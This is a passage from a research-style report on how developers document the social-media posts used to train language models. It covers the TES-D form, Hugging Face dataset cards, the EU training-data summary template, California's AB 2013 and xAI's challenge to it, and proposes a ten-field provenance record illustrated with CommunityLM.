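All these errors depend on the target population, which developers of text generators often don't name. GPT-4chan's training data would have a very large coverage error as a sample of Americans but almost none as a sample of people who post on /pol/. If a developer never says whom the model should write like, the selection has no defined error under TED-On, and outsiders can't judge it.

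In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined 16 resources, including well-known tests of language models. All 16 documented something specific about where their content came from, but none specified the people or settings whose needs the results should reflect. These resources are mostly tests rather than training collections, so the counts may not apply to training data. The paper's standard for documenting a source is also fairly lenient for this report's purposes, since it accepts "Reddit" as an example. A platform's name alone gives little information about whose posts are in a dataset, as DialoGPT's filters and Pushshift's different versions show.

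### TES-D and an invented dataset of verified users

Fröhling, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)*, turned TED-On into a form. They matched the relevant questions from Datasheets for Datasets to TED-On's research stages and wrote new ones where they found gaps. TES-D consists of 42 questions, a diagram for notes, and a manual that explains why the answers matter.

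Suppose a developer takes an archive of tweets from 2018, looks up in 2025 which of their authors have a badge, keeps those authors' English tweets and removes accounts that software flags as bots. The table shows how the developer could answer the five TES-D questions closest to account selection.

| TES-D question | A short, honest answer | What a full answer would add |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6: What is known about the platform's population? | Twitter users in 2018 | How they differ from the people the model should write like |
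| 4.5: Is it a sample, and what was the strategy? | English tweets by verified users | How much of Twitter the archive covers, and how the developer looked up the badges |
| 4.6: Which groups did the criteria include or exclude? | Unverified users are excluded | People who bought a badge after 2018 are in, and people who lost theirs are out |
| 4.7: What period does the collection cover, and what effect did that have? | January to December 2018 | The badges date from 2025, after X began selling them |
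| 5.11: Which users were excluded, and why? | Likely bots | The software, its cut-off and the number of accounts removed |

Each short answer is true, but together they would lead most readers to picture the journalists and public figures whom Twitter verified in 2018, a mistake the full answers would correct.

The manual makes full answers more likely. Its instructions for question 4.7 are to describe events that may have changed who uses the platform, and a careful developer might mention the sale of badges there. The developer could also mention it under question 3.1, which covers the platform's key characteristics at the time of collection. But none of the 42 questions is specifically about the date when the developer applied the selection rule, which can be years after people wrote the posts.

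None of them specifically covers the number of posts per account either, which is a little surprising, because Sen and colleagues point out in TED-On that sampling tweets rather than accounts overrepresents people who tweet more. Someone could document a collection in which 10% of the people wrote 91% of the posts, answer every question honestly and never mention that figure. Question 5.12 comes close by asking for any information that would let others adjust the results to a target population. A record of which account wrote each post would qualify, if the developer had kept it.

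TES-D still comes closest to passing the test. An honest "no" to question 5.11 would rule out a hidden bot filter, while a datasheet could easily leave it unclear whether one was used. An answer to question 5.8, on whether anyone inferred the characteristics of individuals, would disclose CommunityLM's party labels. A developer who answered 4.5, 4.6 and 5.11 in full would have given the selection rule, the main groups it favoured and the accounts removed afterwards. An outsider could predict a good deal from that, but not how much weight the most active people had.

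### How often people fill in the forms

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face as of March 16, 2023. Hugging Face provides a template for a *dataset card*, the descriptive page published with a dataset. Only 58.2% of the datasets had a card, and nearly half of those cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any content.

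Documentation is better for the datasets people use, since datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among non-empty cards, 86.0% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had something in all five main sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. Popularity may lead to better documentation or result from it, but a developer who sticks to well-known datasets will usually find a card.

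In the top 100 cards, the sections describing the dataset and its structure took up about 70% of the text. The section on considerations for using the data, which includes biases and limitations, took up 2.1%. Yang, Liang and Zou counted a section as complete if there was anything under its heading.

*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports that 71.52% of 6,758 datasets had no dataset card. The researchers also graded how fully each section of 321 sampled cards was documented. They found full or partial content 68% of the time in the description section, but only 17% of the time in the section on how the dataset was created. Hugging Face's template puts the data's source, collection and producers in that creation section, so a list of user accounts would go there too.

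Some dataset cards mention a list of users. Yang, Liang and Zou quote one whose makers admit to "restricting our scope to the list of keywords and users we created". That is more candid than most cards, but the quoted passage doesn't say which users were on the list or how the makers chose them. A reader would expect the selection to skew the data but wouldn't know in which direction.

Licences are much simpler to record than selection rules, but people often get them wrong too. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, which audits AI training datasets, reported that many had no explicit licence information and that hosting sites sometimes listed a more permissive licence than the creators intended. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) summarises those audits and adds one of 1,015 datasets labelled with common permissive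 licences, which let others reuse the data if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications at the other end of the same supply chains.

Information also gets lost between a dataset and the models trained on it. Jewitt and colleagues found that even when a dataset had a complete notice, only 27.59% of the models kept it. They started with about 152,000 Hugging Face models, made up of every model with at least one "like" and the models those came from. They could connect only 26% of these to a training dataset on the site, either directly or through an earlier model. For the rest, even a perfect dataset card wouldn't help an outsider, who wouldn't know which card to read.

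### Descriptions that don't match the methods

A completed record can also be wrong. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. They compared claims about each dataset with the methods section of its paper, the linked repository and, where possible, the released files.

The usual descriptions of two of the Hausa datasets overstated the role of native speakers or experts in writing the text. Descriptions of TukaBench implied that native speakers had composed its prompts in African languages, but its makers had written them in English, translated them by machine and then had native speakers edit them. UbuntuGuard was known for being written by experts, but its paper explains that they wrote only the original English material. In both cases the methods section was accurate, and the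 error was in shorter accounts of the dataset. A plausible description also initially led the auditors to list a dataset under Hausa that contained no Hausa.

These errors concern language, but a user list could get lost in the same way. Hu and colleagues described the CommunityLM tweets briefly and left the selection rule to the earlier paper. If someone built another dataset from theirs and summarised it again, readers might have to go back two papers to find the rule.

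Onuoha and colleagues also found that four of the Swahili datasets, AfriSenti, PolitiKweli, AfriHate and a set of political hate speech, draw on an overlapping pool of tweets with different labels. A tweet in PolitiKweli could also be in AfriHate and the hate-speech set, so a developer who combined all four without removing duplicates could train on it three times. By the mixture formula, the tweet's author would then have three times the weight calculated from any one dataset. A form for a single dataset can't easily reveal this overlap, so even if all four were documented accurately, the developer would have to compare the tweets to find it.

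A dataset's released files can also differ from its paper. TukaBench's paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the public release has 300. If a collection of social-media posts were released with some missing, the paper's account of who was in it could be wrong for the public release, depending on whose posts were left out.

### Shorter forms and automated extraction

One objection to a form like TES-D is that hardly anyone will answer 42 questions when most people don't complete Hugging Face's template. Shortening the form would probably remove the questions that matter here. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) presents a shorter datasheet for machine-translation data, which an expert can fill in without having created the dataset. It omits the question about when the data were collected, because creators rarely publish the answer, and all the questions about cleaning, because the expert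 would most likely know nothing about it.

That was sensible for their purpose, since unanswerable questions waste people's time. For a data dump of posts, though, it would remove the place to record a bot filter or a late download. Who fills in the form also matters, because the person who ran the scraper can answer in minutes questions that a later user may never be able to answer. Fröhling and colleagues have therefore begun to build TES-D into a programming environment, so that researchers can document a dataset while they create it.

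Others hope that language models can fill in the documentation by reading the paper that describes a dataset. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) report in *CroissantMiner* that people were creating more than 32,000 datasets a month on Hugging Face in 2025, which is far too many to document by hand. To test how well language models do this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in 30 Croissant fields for 602 dataset papers, and 22 people checked the entries for 102 of them. They then scored other systems on 88 of the checked papers, with 1 as a perfect score. They used fixed rules to grade simple fields and another language model to grade longer answers, with half credit for longer answers that were nearly right.

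The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading each whole paper once, scored 0.709. It got 0.752 on the 10 core fields, such as name and licence, and 0.687 on the 20 responsible-AI fields. Dividing the work into several steps lowered the same model's score to between 0.566 and 0.652. The comparison may slightly favour Claude models, because a Claude model wrote the first drafts of the checked answers.

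In the draft entries that human checkers marked as faulty, 43.0% of the errors were incomplete answers and only 9.7% were inventions. The low share of inventions is reassuring for someone who wants a rough description, but incomplete answers are a bigger problem when documenting a selection rule. For example, "users who follow politicians from one party" seems complete but leaves out the thresholds of six and two.

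Newer models will probably do better, but they can't extract information that a paper leaves out. In the checked papers, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields had no answer in the text. Across all 602 papers, fewer than a quarter gave the period of data collection, while more than 90% discussed the dataset's limitations. No human checked the entries for 500 of those papers, so these two shares are approximate. A good tool would leave the missing fields blank, but a worse one might fill them with a plausible account, which *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* treats as a defect.

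Zhang, Li and colleagues tested automated model and data cards on 2,541 cases and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources. Their systems had to work from the paper alone, while the reference answers also drew on the code repository and the Hugging Face page, because papers often omit practical details. User lists are one such detail. The names behind the Twitter Turing Test were in text files in a repository, so a tool that read only a written description of the project would have missed them.

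Software is better suited to counting than to interpreting a paper. A short script could count how many posts each account contributed to a collection, without relying on anyone's memory or description. None of the forms has a question specifically about this. The script would need usernames, or at least a code for each account. Wald and Pfahler removed the usernames from their forum dumps before training, which protects people's privacy but prevents anyone who received only the cleaned text from doing the count.

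## What disclosure laws reveal about social-media training data

Datasheets are optional, but since August 2025 companies that release a general-purpose AI model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. California has had a similar rule since January 2026. Under these laws, companies have disclosed a few facts they had not volunteered, such as xAI's use of X posts to pretrain Grok. But a company can comply with either law without revealing whose posts it chose.

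### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models ("providers") to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which also explains the Commission's reasoning. The form covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and open models are not exempt. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027, so xAI doesn't yet have to publish a summary for Grok 4, which it launched in July 2025.

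The Commission mainly had copyright holders in mind, but it also hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model "assess the diversity of the data" and help researchers judge the model's limitations. Both groups would want to know whose posts the data includes.

A provider first gives the total amount of training text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000 and would include both BERTweet's collection and PaLM's entire training set. The total covers all kinds of text, so it doesn't show how much came from social media. The provider also describes the types of content, and the Commission gives "social media comments" as one example.

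What else the provider must publish depends on how it got the posts.

| How the provider got the posts | What it must publish |
|---|---|
| A free public archive that makes up over 3% of the public data used | The archive's name, a link and, if it used only part, the "general approach to selecting those parts" |
| A smaller public archive | A general description of the content |
| A commercial licence from the platform | Whether it has any such licences, and for which kinds of data, such as text or images |
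| Its own scraping | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection dates, a description of the content, and the largest 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Its own platform | A general description of the services involved, and the kinds of data |

Only providers in the first row have to explain how they selected the posts, and few social-media archives are big enough to qualify. A provider that uses 10 trillion tokens of public text datasets has to name an archive only if it supplies more than 300 billion of them. BERTweet's tweets total about 21 billion tokens.

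Providers measure an archive after filtering it, so on a plain reading of the rules, the more people's posts a provider filters out, the less likely it is to have to disclose the filtering. Suppose a provider has an archive of 400 billion tokens and 9.6 trillion tokens of other public text. If it keeps the whole archive, that is 4% of the total, and it must name the archive. If it keeps only the posts of verified users, and these come to 20 billion tokens, the share falls to about 0.2%, and it no longer has to name the archive or explain the selection. The European Commission rules out splitting a dataset to get under the threshold but doesn't discuss this case.

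Licensed posts require even less disclosure. Google could account for its Reddit agreement by ticking "yes" and "text", without naming Reddit. The Commission justifies this by noting that the rightsholders are parties to these agreements. That makes sense for a newspaper that licenses its own articles, but the people who wrote Reddit's comments did not negotiate its contracts.

For scraped posts, providers list domain names. A forum with its own website would therefore appear if it supplied enough text, so a provider that scraped Gab heavily would have to list gab.com. Subreddits would not appear separately because they are all on reddit.com. A provider that scraped only NoNewNormal, the subreddit that opposed COVID-19 measures, would list the same domain as one that scraped all of Reddit. Providers don't have to report how much text came from each site, and smaller companies can list only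 the largest 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The European Commission also decided not to require providers to disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources, and it treats exactly how they curate their data as confidential. There is a field for measures to remove illegal content, but the instructions exclude "data selection practices" from it.

The mandatory fields also leave out retrieved material unless the model learns from it, although the Commission accepts that such material may significantly influence the output. If the template had applied to Grok in July 2025, the summary would not have included the hateful threads that xAI blamed for Grok's replies.

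### Two sets of accounts with the same summary

Suppose two providers scrape X during the same months and each collects 50 billion tokens. One takes posts only from verified accounts, and the other takes a random sample of all posts. Both would tick the same size box, describe the content as social-media posts, give the same dates and list x.com. An outsider comparing the two summaries would have no reason to expect the models to write differently.

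The provider that used verified accounts could mention the badge in one of the optional comment boxes or in its description of the scraped content, which should include any "demographic characteristics". Another field covers national, regional or demographic features of the training data as a whole, but providers have to fill it in only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. A provider that wrote "posts from a large social-media platform" could reasonably argue that it had complied.

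The template should work better for fine-tuning. A company that becomes the provider of a new model by modifying an existing one reports only the data it added and names the original model. If it fine-tuned almost entirely on a public archive of one party's tweets, the archive would be far above the 3% threshold, and the company would have to name it and link to it. A reader could then look for the original selection rule. But the law covers only general-purpose models, so many small projects probably fall outside it.

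### xAI's two summaries for Grok

xAI dated its first summary for Grok 4.5 July 8, 2026, six days before the model went on the EU market. A second version, dated August 12, also covers Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of the same model. The table compares what xAI wrote in July with what xAI, by then renamed SpacexAI, wrote in August.

| Subject | July 8 | August 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Social-media text | "social media posts" | "X social media posts" |
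| Main scraped domains | Categories such as "community sites", with no site named | Domains that "may comprise" services "like the X social media platform" |
| Period of scraping | January 2024 to June 2026 | Same |
| Latest data | June 2026, with continuous refinement on new data afterwards | Same |
| Data from the company's other services | Yes, but it describes only interactions with Grok | Same |
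| Large public datasets | None named | None named |
| X users who opted out | Excluded | Excluded |

The July version mentions X only once, in the field about copyright opt-outs, where xAI states that it does not train on X data from users who have opted out. This implies that it does train on data from other users. The opt-out is the only rule in either version about whose posts are included. The July version does not give the number of users who opted out, and the template does not require it.

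In August, xAI added X's name to the descriptions of text, images, audio and video. The template requires a list of the largest domains, but xAI gave only categories and one example, X, introduced by "may", so readers can't tell where X ranked among the sources.

Listing X among the scraped domains is also strange, because xAI owns the platform and has no need to scrape it. The template's separate section for user data explicitly covers a provider's social-media platforms. In that section of both versions, xAI confirmed that it had trained on data from its other services, but the description that follows covers only Grok. If the X posts came directly from the company's own database, the scraping dates don't apply to them. Even if xAI did scrape them, a crawler running in 2024 could have picked up posts from 2009, so the summaries give a latest date for the posts but no earliest one.

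Those dates matter to anyone trying to work out the effect of a verified badge, because the badge's meaning changed when X began selling it. But neither version mentions badges, follower counts or likes, so xAI may not have used them. In both, xAI says it "curated and filtered" the training data for quality and safety, but it doesn't describe the quality filter. If the filter resembled the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, it might have favoured long, impersonal posts, but this is speculation.

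According to the August version, the data added for Grok 4.6 included anonymised records of people's work in Cursor, an AI coding tool. xAI doesn't mention new X posts at that stage, but the word "included" doesn't rule them out, and xAI also reports continuing to refine the model on newer data.

The company didn't explain why it revised its description of Grok 4.5. The revised description appeared ten days after the EU began enforcing the rules, which may be a coincidence.

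Meta was more direct from the start, since its July 2026 summary for Muse Spark already named Facebook and Instagram. After xAI's revision, the two companies are about equally informative. Each names its platform and gives one broad rule for whose posts are included. Meta's rule is that the posts are public, and xAI's is that the user hasn't opted out. Neither rule helps determine whether most of the text came from journalists, celebrities or people who constantly argue about politics.

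### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives each summary two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency and one for usefulness, and scores each section of the form. Dick Blankvoort, Harshvardhan Pandit and Maximilian Gahntz published the method at an academic conference in 2026. The lab bases its assessments on the AI Act and the Commission's notice.

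By early December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but couldn't find one for. That list is preliminary, and some providers may have published a summary in an obscure place or argue that another model's summary covers theirs.

Grok 4.5 received a C for both transparency and usefulness. Muse Spark received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, even though Meta had named its platforms. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic also received a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Only 11 of the 64 summaries scored B+ or better for usefulness. The grades cover the whole form, including copyright and synthetic data, so they are a poor guide to how well a company described the social-media posts in its training data.

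So the template allows much better answers than the largest companies have given. But even a summary graded A+ might not show whose posts the provider used, because a provider can answer every question well without including that information.

The summaries were incomplete when enforcement began. AIAL's earlier *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated August 7, reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this. For example, Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the report found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary, so the summary couldn't help anyone check the allegation.

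The researchers also objected to words such as "may", which leave it unclear whether a company did something. Five days later, xAI used "may" in its revised answer about domains. Many providers had named Common Crawl, the public web archive, without specifying which dated versions they used. Omitting the version would also be a problem for an archive such as Pushshift's, whose versions cover different numbers of subreddits.

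The summaries were hard to find. AIAL found some only by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

### Enforcement since August 2026

More companies have published summaries as enforcement has approached and begun. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none as of March 2026. All three had done so by December. The number of summaries AIAL found doubled between August and December, though some of that growth came from new models and more searching.

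The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on August 2. Providers that break them can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 AI companies, including some that had not published the training-data form, how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

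The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, and it could insist that xAI replace its categories with a list of domains. That would clearly help copyright holders, but someone who wants to know whose posts are in Grok would mostly learn that x.com is on the list. The office will not check whether a provider used particular works, so it is unlikely to examine whether a description of millions of posts is accurate.

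The later deadline for older models leaves another gap. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that companies might present new models as updates to old ones to delay their summaries. xAI published a summary for Grok 4.6 when it released that update, but Grok 4.5 already had one, so presenting 4.6 as an update would not have delayed its summary.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026. Before making a generative AI system available to Californians, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the 12 topics it must cover:

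- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range or an estimate
- the types of data
- whether the data include material protected by intellectual property rights
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them
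- when the developer collected them, and whether it is still collecting
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

For social media, California's law goes further than the EU template in some respects. A developer that licensed Reddit's data has to name the sources or owners of its datasets, whereas in the EU it can tick a box. A developer that removed bots or offensive posts would have to mention the cleaning and its purpose. But none of the required topics covers how the developer chose accounts, and "we removed low-quality posts to improve performance" would be a plausible answer about cleaning. California also doesn't require a list of domains.

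The law also applies to small projects, since it sets no minimum company size. It covers free systems and substantial changes to existing ones, including those made by fine-tuning. It applies only to systems released since January 2022, so the Twitter Turing Test came out too early, but a hobbyist who launched a similar game for Californians today would apparently have to post a summary. That summary might be more informative than a large company's, because it would be hard to describe a single dataset of Republicans' tweets without mentioning whose tweets they were.

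Large companies have posted much broader descriptions. According to Popular AI, OpenAI grouped its data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and said it began collecting it around 2018. Data licensed from Reddit would presumably count as partnership data, and scraped posts as public material. xAI's summary also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Neither set of categories helps a reader much in predicting how a model will write about politicians.

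AB 2013 doesn't set its own penalties. A legislative analysis suggested the state would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argues that the law is too vague and compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. It also argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation.

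Much of the case depends on how strictly judges should review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. California treats the summaries as factual information about a product, which would call for a more lenient test. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the disclosures as "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between models.

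On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. In passages quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training datasets to evaluate xAI's models.

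MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal's view that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood needed to suspend the law. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on November 18. One of its judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. The court will decide only whether to suspend the law for now, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until then.

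### The trade-secret argument

xAI's argument for secrecy is that finding good training data costs a lot of time and money, and a competitor who learns what a company used can skip the search. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

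California replies that its law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal made a similar complaint in a March order, which criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Some critics doubt that developers have much to hide. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* calls it an open secret that developers pretrain on essentially the same public data. This may be true of web pages, but it is less convincing for social media, because no other company has xAI's access to X's posts or Meta's access to Facebook's.

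Another objection, from the advocacy group CAIDP's page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, is that xAI is claiming other people's information as its own secret. Users did write the posts, and many are public, but US trade-secret law can protect a compilation of material that others wrote if the selection is valuable and the company has kept it secret.

The argument for secrecy is weak when applied to a platform's name. Everyone would expect the owner of X to train on X posts, and knowing that it does wouldn't give a rival access to them. xAI had also named X itself in its EU summary on August 12, about three weeks before it filed the reply brief in which it warned the appeals court about partial accounts of its sources.

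A selection rule is a better candidate for a trade secret. The brain-rot experiment showed that the choice of tweets can affect how well a model reasons. If xAI spent months finding a filter that improved Grok and then had to disclose it, Meta could apply the same filter to its own posts without doing the research. So the claim to secrecy is strongest for the information that outsiders most need to predict a skew.

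The more general a summary is, the less it helps people identify bias. A summary broad enough to keep every filter secret would usually be too broad to reveal a preference for one party's supporters. This is a problem for California, whose lawyers argue that the summaries help people see where a model's biases might come from. The Open Markets Institute, which supports the law, also expects basic disclosures to help identify bias.

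Regulators could see more than the public does. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documentation from a provider, and Article 92 allows it to run its own evaluations of a model. The Office could therefore ask xAI how the company selected X posts, without publishing the answer. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that such access is necessary but not enough, because companies don't have to present their safety decisions as decisions. Similarly, if nobody at a company wrote down why it kept some social-media accounts and dropped others, the Office might receive thousands of pages of documentation and still have to work out the rule from the code.

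## What a provenance record would need to show

An account's influence on a model depends on whether the selection rule includes it, how many of its posts remain after collection and filtering, and how heavily the developer trains on those posts. An outsider who had these facts could estimate the weights in the mixture formula without reading the posts.

The ten fields in the table are a proposal that follows from this reasoning, not an existing standard. TES-D, Fröhling and colleagues' form for platform data, covers several of them, but the EU's template covers very few.

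| Field | What the developer would write | Skew it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Who compiled the user list, from what sources, and which version | A lopsided seed list |
| 2. Selection rule | The criterion, with every threshold | People the rule leaves out, such as those who follow both parties |
| 3. Date of each attribute | When the developer read badges, follows, likes or locations | Badges or follows that changed after people wrote the posts |
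| 4. Platform and access route | Live stream, search, timelines, archive or licence, with its limits | Thin coverage of busy days, or only recent posts from heavy posters |
| 5. Dates of posts and download | First and last post, and when the collector saved them | Dated topics, and posts lost to suspensions |
| 6. Counts at each step | Accounts and posts before and after every filter | A filter that removes more of one group than another |
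| 7. Posts per account | The share of text from the busiest 1% and 10% | A few people writing most of the text |
| 8. Bots, deletions, replies and retweets | The rule and software for each | Automated accounts, or the loss of people who mostly reply |
| 9. Balancing | Caps, group weights and removal of duplicates | Groups with equal text but very different numbers of people |
| 10. Training | Stage, share of the mixture, passes and learning rate | Whether the skew is likely to be visible at all |

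### Dates, routes and counts

Some dataset makers already publish parts of such a record. *Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes a Twitter collection whose makers kept the tracked accounts in a file called "accounts.txt", numbered their releases and listed the known gaps. They also searched for older tweets whenever they added a keyword, so someone who had only the date when tracking of each keyword began would get the coverage wrong. *Mining the first 100 days*, which documents 218 million tweets about the start of Donald Trump's first term, gives the dates, the number of tweets and the number of different users for several of its searches. Counting users takes little extra work for a developer who can already count tweets.

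The access route matters because each route has its own limits. According to Methods Bites, a blog on social-science methods, Twitter's older free interface returned at most 3,200 tweets or the past seven days of tweets. A limit of 3,200 tweets per person happens to cap heavy posters, but it also shortens the period their tweets cover. Someone who tweets 100 times a day reaches the limit in about a month, while someone who tweets once a day takes almost nine years. A collection built from timelines would therefore contain heavy posters' views on this month's news and light posters' views on most of a decade. *Mega-COV* (2020), which collected timelines from about a million users, reduced this problem by collecting again every two weeks.

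Mega-COV also shows why a provenance record needs a field for replies and retweets. Of its 1.5 billion tweets, 34% are retweets and 25% are replies, so a developer who dropped both would lose about three-fifths of the collection. Mega-COV keeps retweets, replies and other tweets separate, so later developers can choose which to include and easily document that choice.

A provenance record would need to give a download date for each copy of a dataset as well as for the original. *A Survey on Automated Sarcasm Detection on Twitter* (2022) explains that Twitter's rules let researchers share only the ID numbers of tweets. Anyone who reused a dataset therefore had to download the tweets again and would miss any that had since disappeared. Images disappear too. *THIS Was Twitter* reports that of 1.675 billion images shared on the platform, 800.3 million were still available in early 2024.

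For posts per account, a developer could add one summary number to the percentages:

N_eff = 1 / Σ_u w_u²

As before, w_u is an account's share of the posts. N_eff is the number of equally active accounts that would give the same concentration. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. In the invented collection of 1,000 accounts, where 100 of them write 91% of the posts, N_eff is about 121. Capping each account at 50 posts raises N_eff to about 576.

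N_eff doesn't show which views the most active posters favor. A developer could show this by reporting each measured characteristic both as a share of posts and as a share of accounts. In the example, the record would list view A at 67% of posts and 43% of accounts. A reader could see the problem from a gap that large, even if the rest of the record looked harmless.

### CommunityLM's model card and a completed record

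CommunityLM's follow thresholds are in the research paper, but many people would find the model on Hugging Face. There, hjian42's model card for the Democratic version gives the number of tweets and their dates, and describes the authors as "Democratic Twitter users". It omits the thresholds and the date of the follow lists, so readers have to use the card's links to the paper and the code to find them.

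The Democratic card also has an error in its sample code, which loads the Republican model, so anyone who copies the code would get the other party's tweets. A record should therefore identify the exact model file it describes.

The next table is a completed record for the Republican model, based on the paper by Jiang and colleagues. "Unknown" marks facts missing from the paper's description of the data.

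| Field | Entry for the Republican model |
|---|---|
| 1. List | 72,186 accounts, chosen by whom they followed among 930 politicians. The politicians come from a 2019 list by Demszky and colleagues, plus federal officeholders and governors from the website Ballotpedia |
| 2. Selection rule | Profile location in the US, according to the program Litecoder; at least 10 original tweets before and after the 2020 election period; follows at least 2 of 457 Republican politicians and none of 473 Democratic ones |
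| 3. Date of each attribute | Follows: February 2022. Locations: unknown |
| 4. Platform and access route | Twitter. Accounts came from a feed of 10% of all tweets. Route for collecting their tweets: unknown |
| 5. Dates of posts and download | Posts: January 1, 2019 to April 10, 2020. Download: unknown |
| 6. Counts at each step | 1,074,650 active US accounts, then 72,186 Republicans; 4,759,441 tweets after dropping those under 10 tokens. Tweets before that filter: unknown |
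| 7. Posts per account | Average of 66. Distribution: unknown |
| 8. Bots, deletions, replies and retweets | Unknown |
| 9. Balancing | Kept every remaining Republican tweet and cut the Democratic collection to the same size. No cap per account mentioned |
| 10. Training | Fine-tuning of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on these tweets alone, 10 passes, default learning rate |

This record is good by current standards, and it takes up only a few pages of the paper. An outsider who read it could predict the direction of the model's opinions, suspect that the follow lists lost some Republicans after Trump's suspension, and see that ten passes over the same tweets might lead the model to copy them.

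The unknown entries are mostly about how much each person contributed to the data. The Republican tweets average 66 per person, but that average would describe almost nobody if posting were as uneven as among the American adults Pew studied in 2019, where the busiest 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. About 7,200 people would then have written 3.8 million of the Republican tweets, or over 500 each, and the other 65,000 would have written about 15 each.

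Writing the record also exposes small errors. The paper defines the election period as ending on "2021-06-31", but June has 30 days. The error affects nothing important here, but a form that checked for valid dates would have rejected it.

### When the brain-rot tweets were written

The tweets in the brain-rot experiment have a more serious dating problem. An earlier version of the paper gave 2010 as the year of collection. In the current version, Xing and colleagues say the tweets were collected in 2023 and cover 2021 to 2023. They link to a dataset on Hugging Face, enryu43's *twitter100m_tweets* (2023), first uploaded on April 30, 2023.

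The dataset card for *twitter100m_tweets* doesn't show when the tweets were posted. It has only a technical list of columns and one line directing readers to a blog post. One column gives the number of times people quoted each tweet. Twitter introduced quote tweets in 2015, so the counts must date from then or later, but the tweets could be older. A tweet posted in 2010 and collected in 2023 would also have a quote count.

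The length of the tweets is better evidence of their date. Twitter limited tweets to 140 characters until late 2017, then allowed 280. Ordinary English averages about four characters per token, so a full tweet from 2010 would be about 35 tokens. The control tweets in the experiment have more than 100 tokens, which under the old limit would mean an average of less than 1.4 characters per token. Even a 280-character tweet needs many links, numbers or odd punctuation to exceed 100 tokens, which fits the paper's figure that 1.3% of tweets are that long. The year 2010 was almost certainly a mistake, and the corrected dates are plausible.

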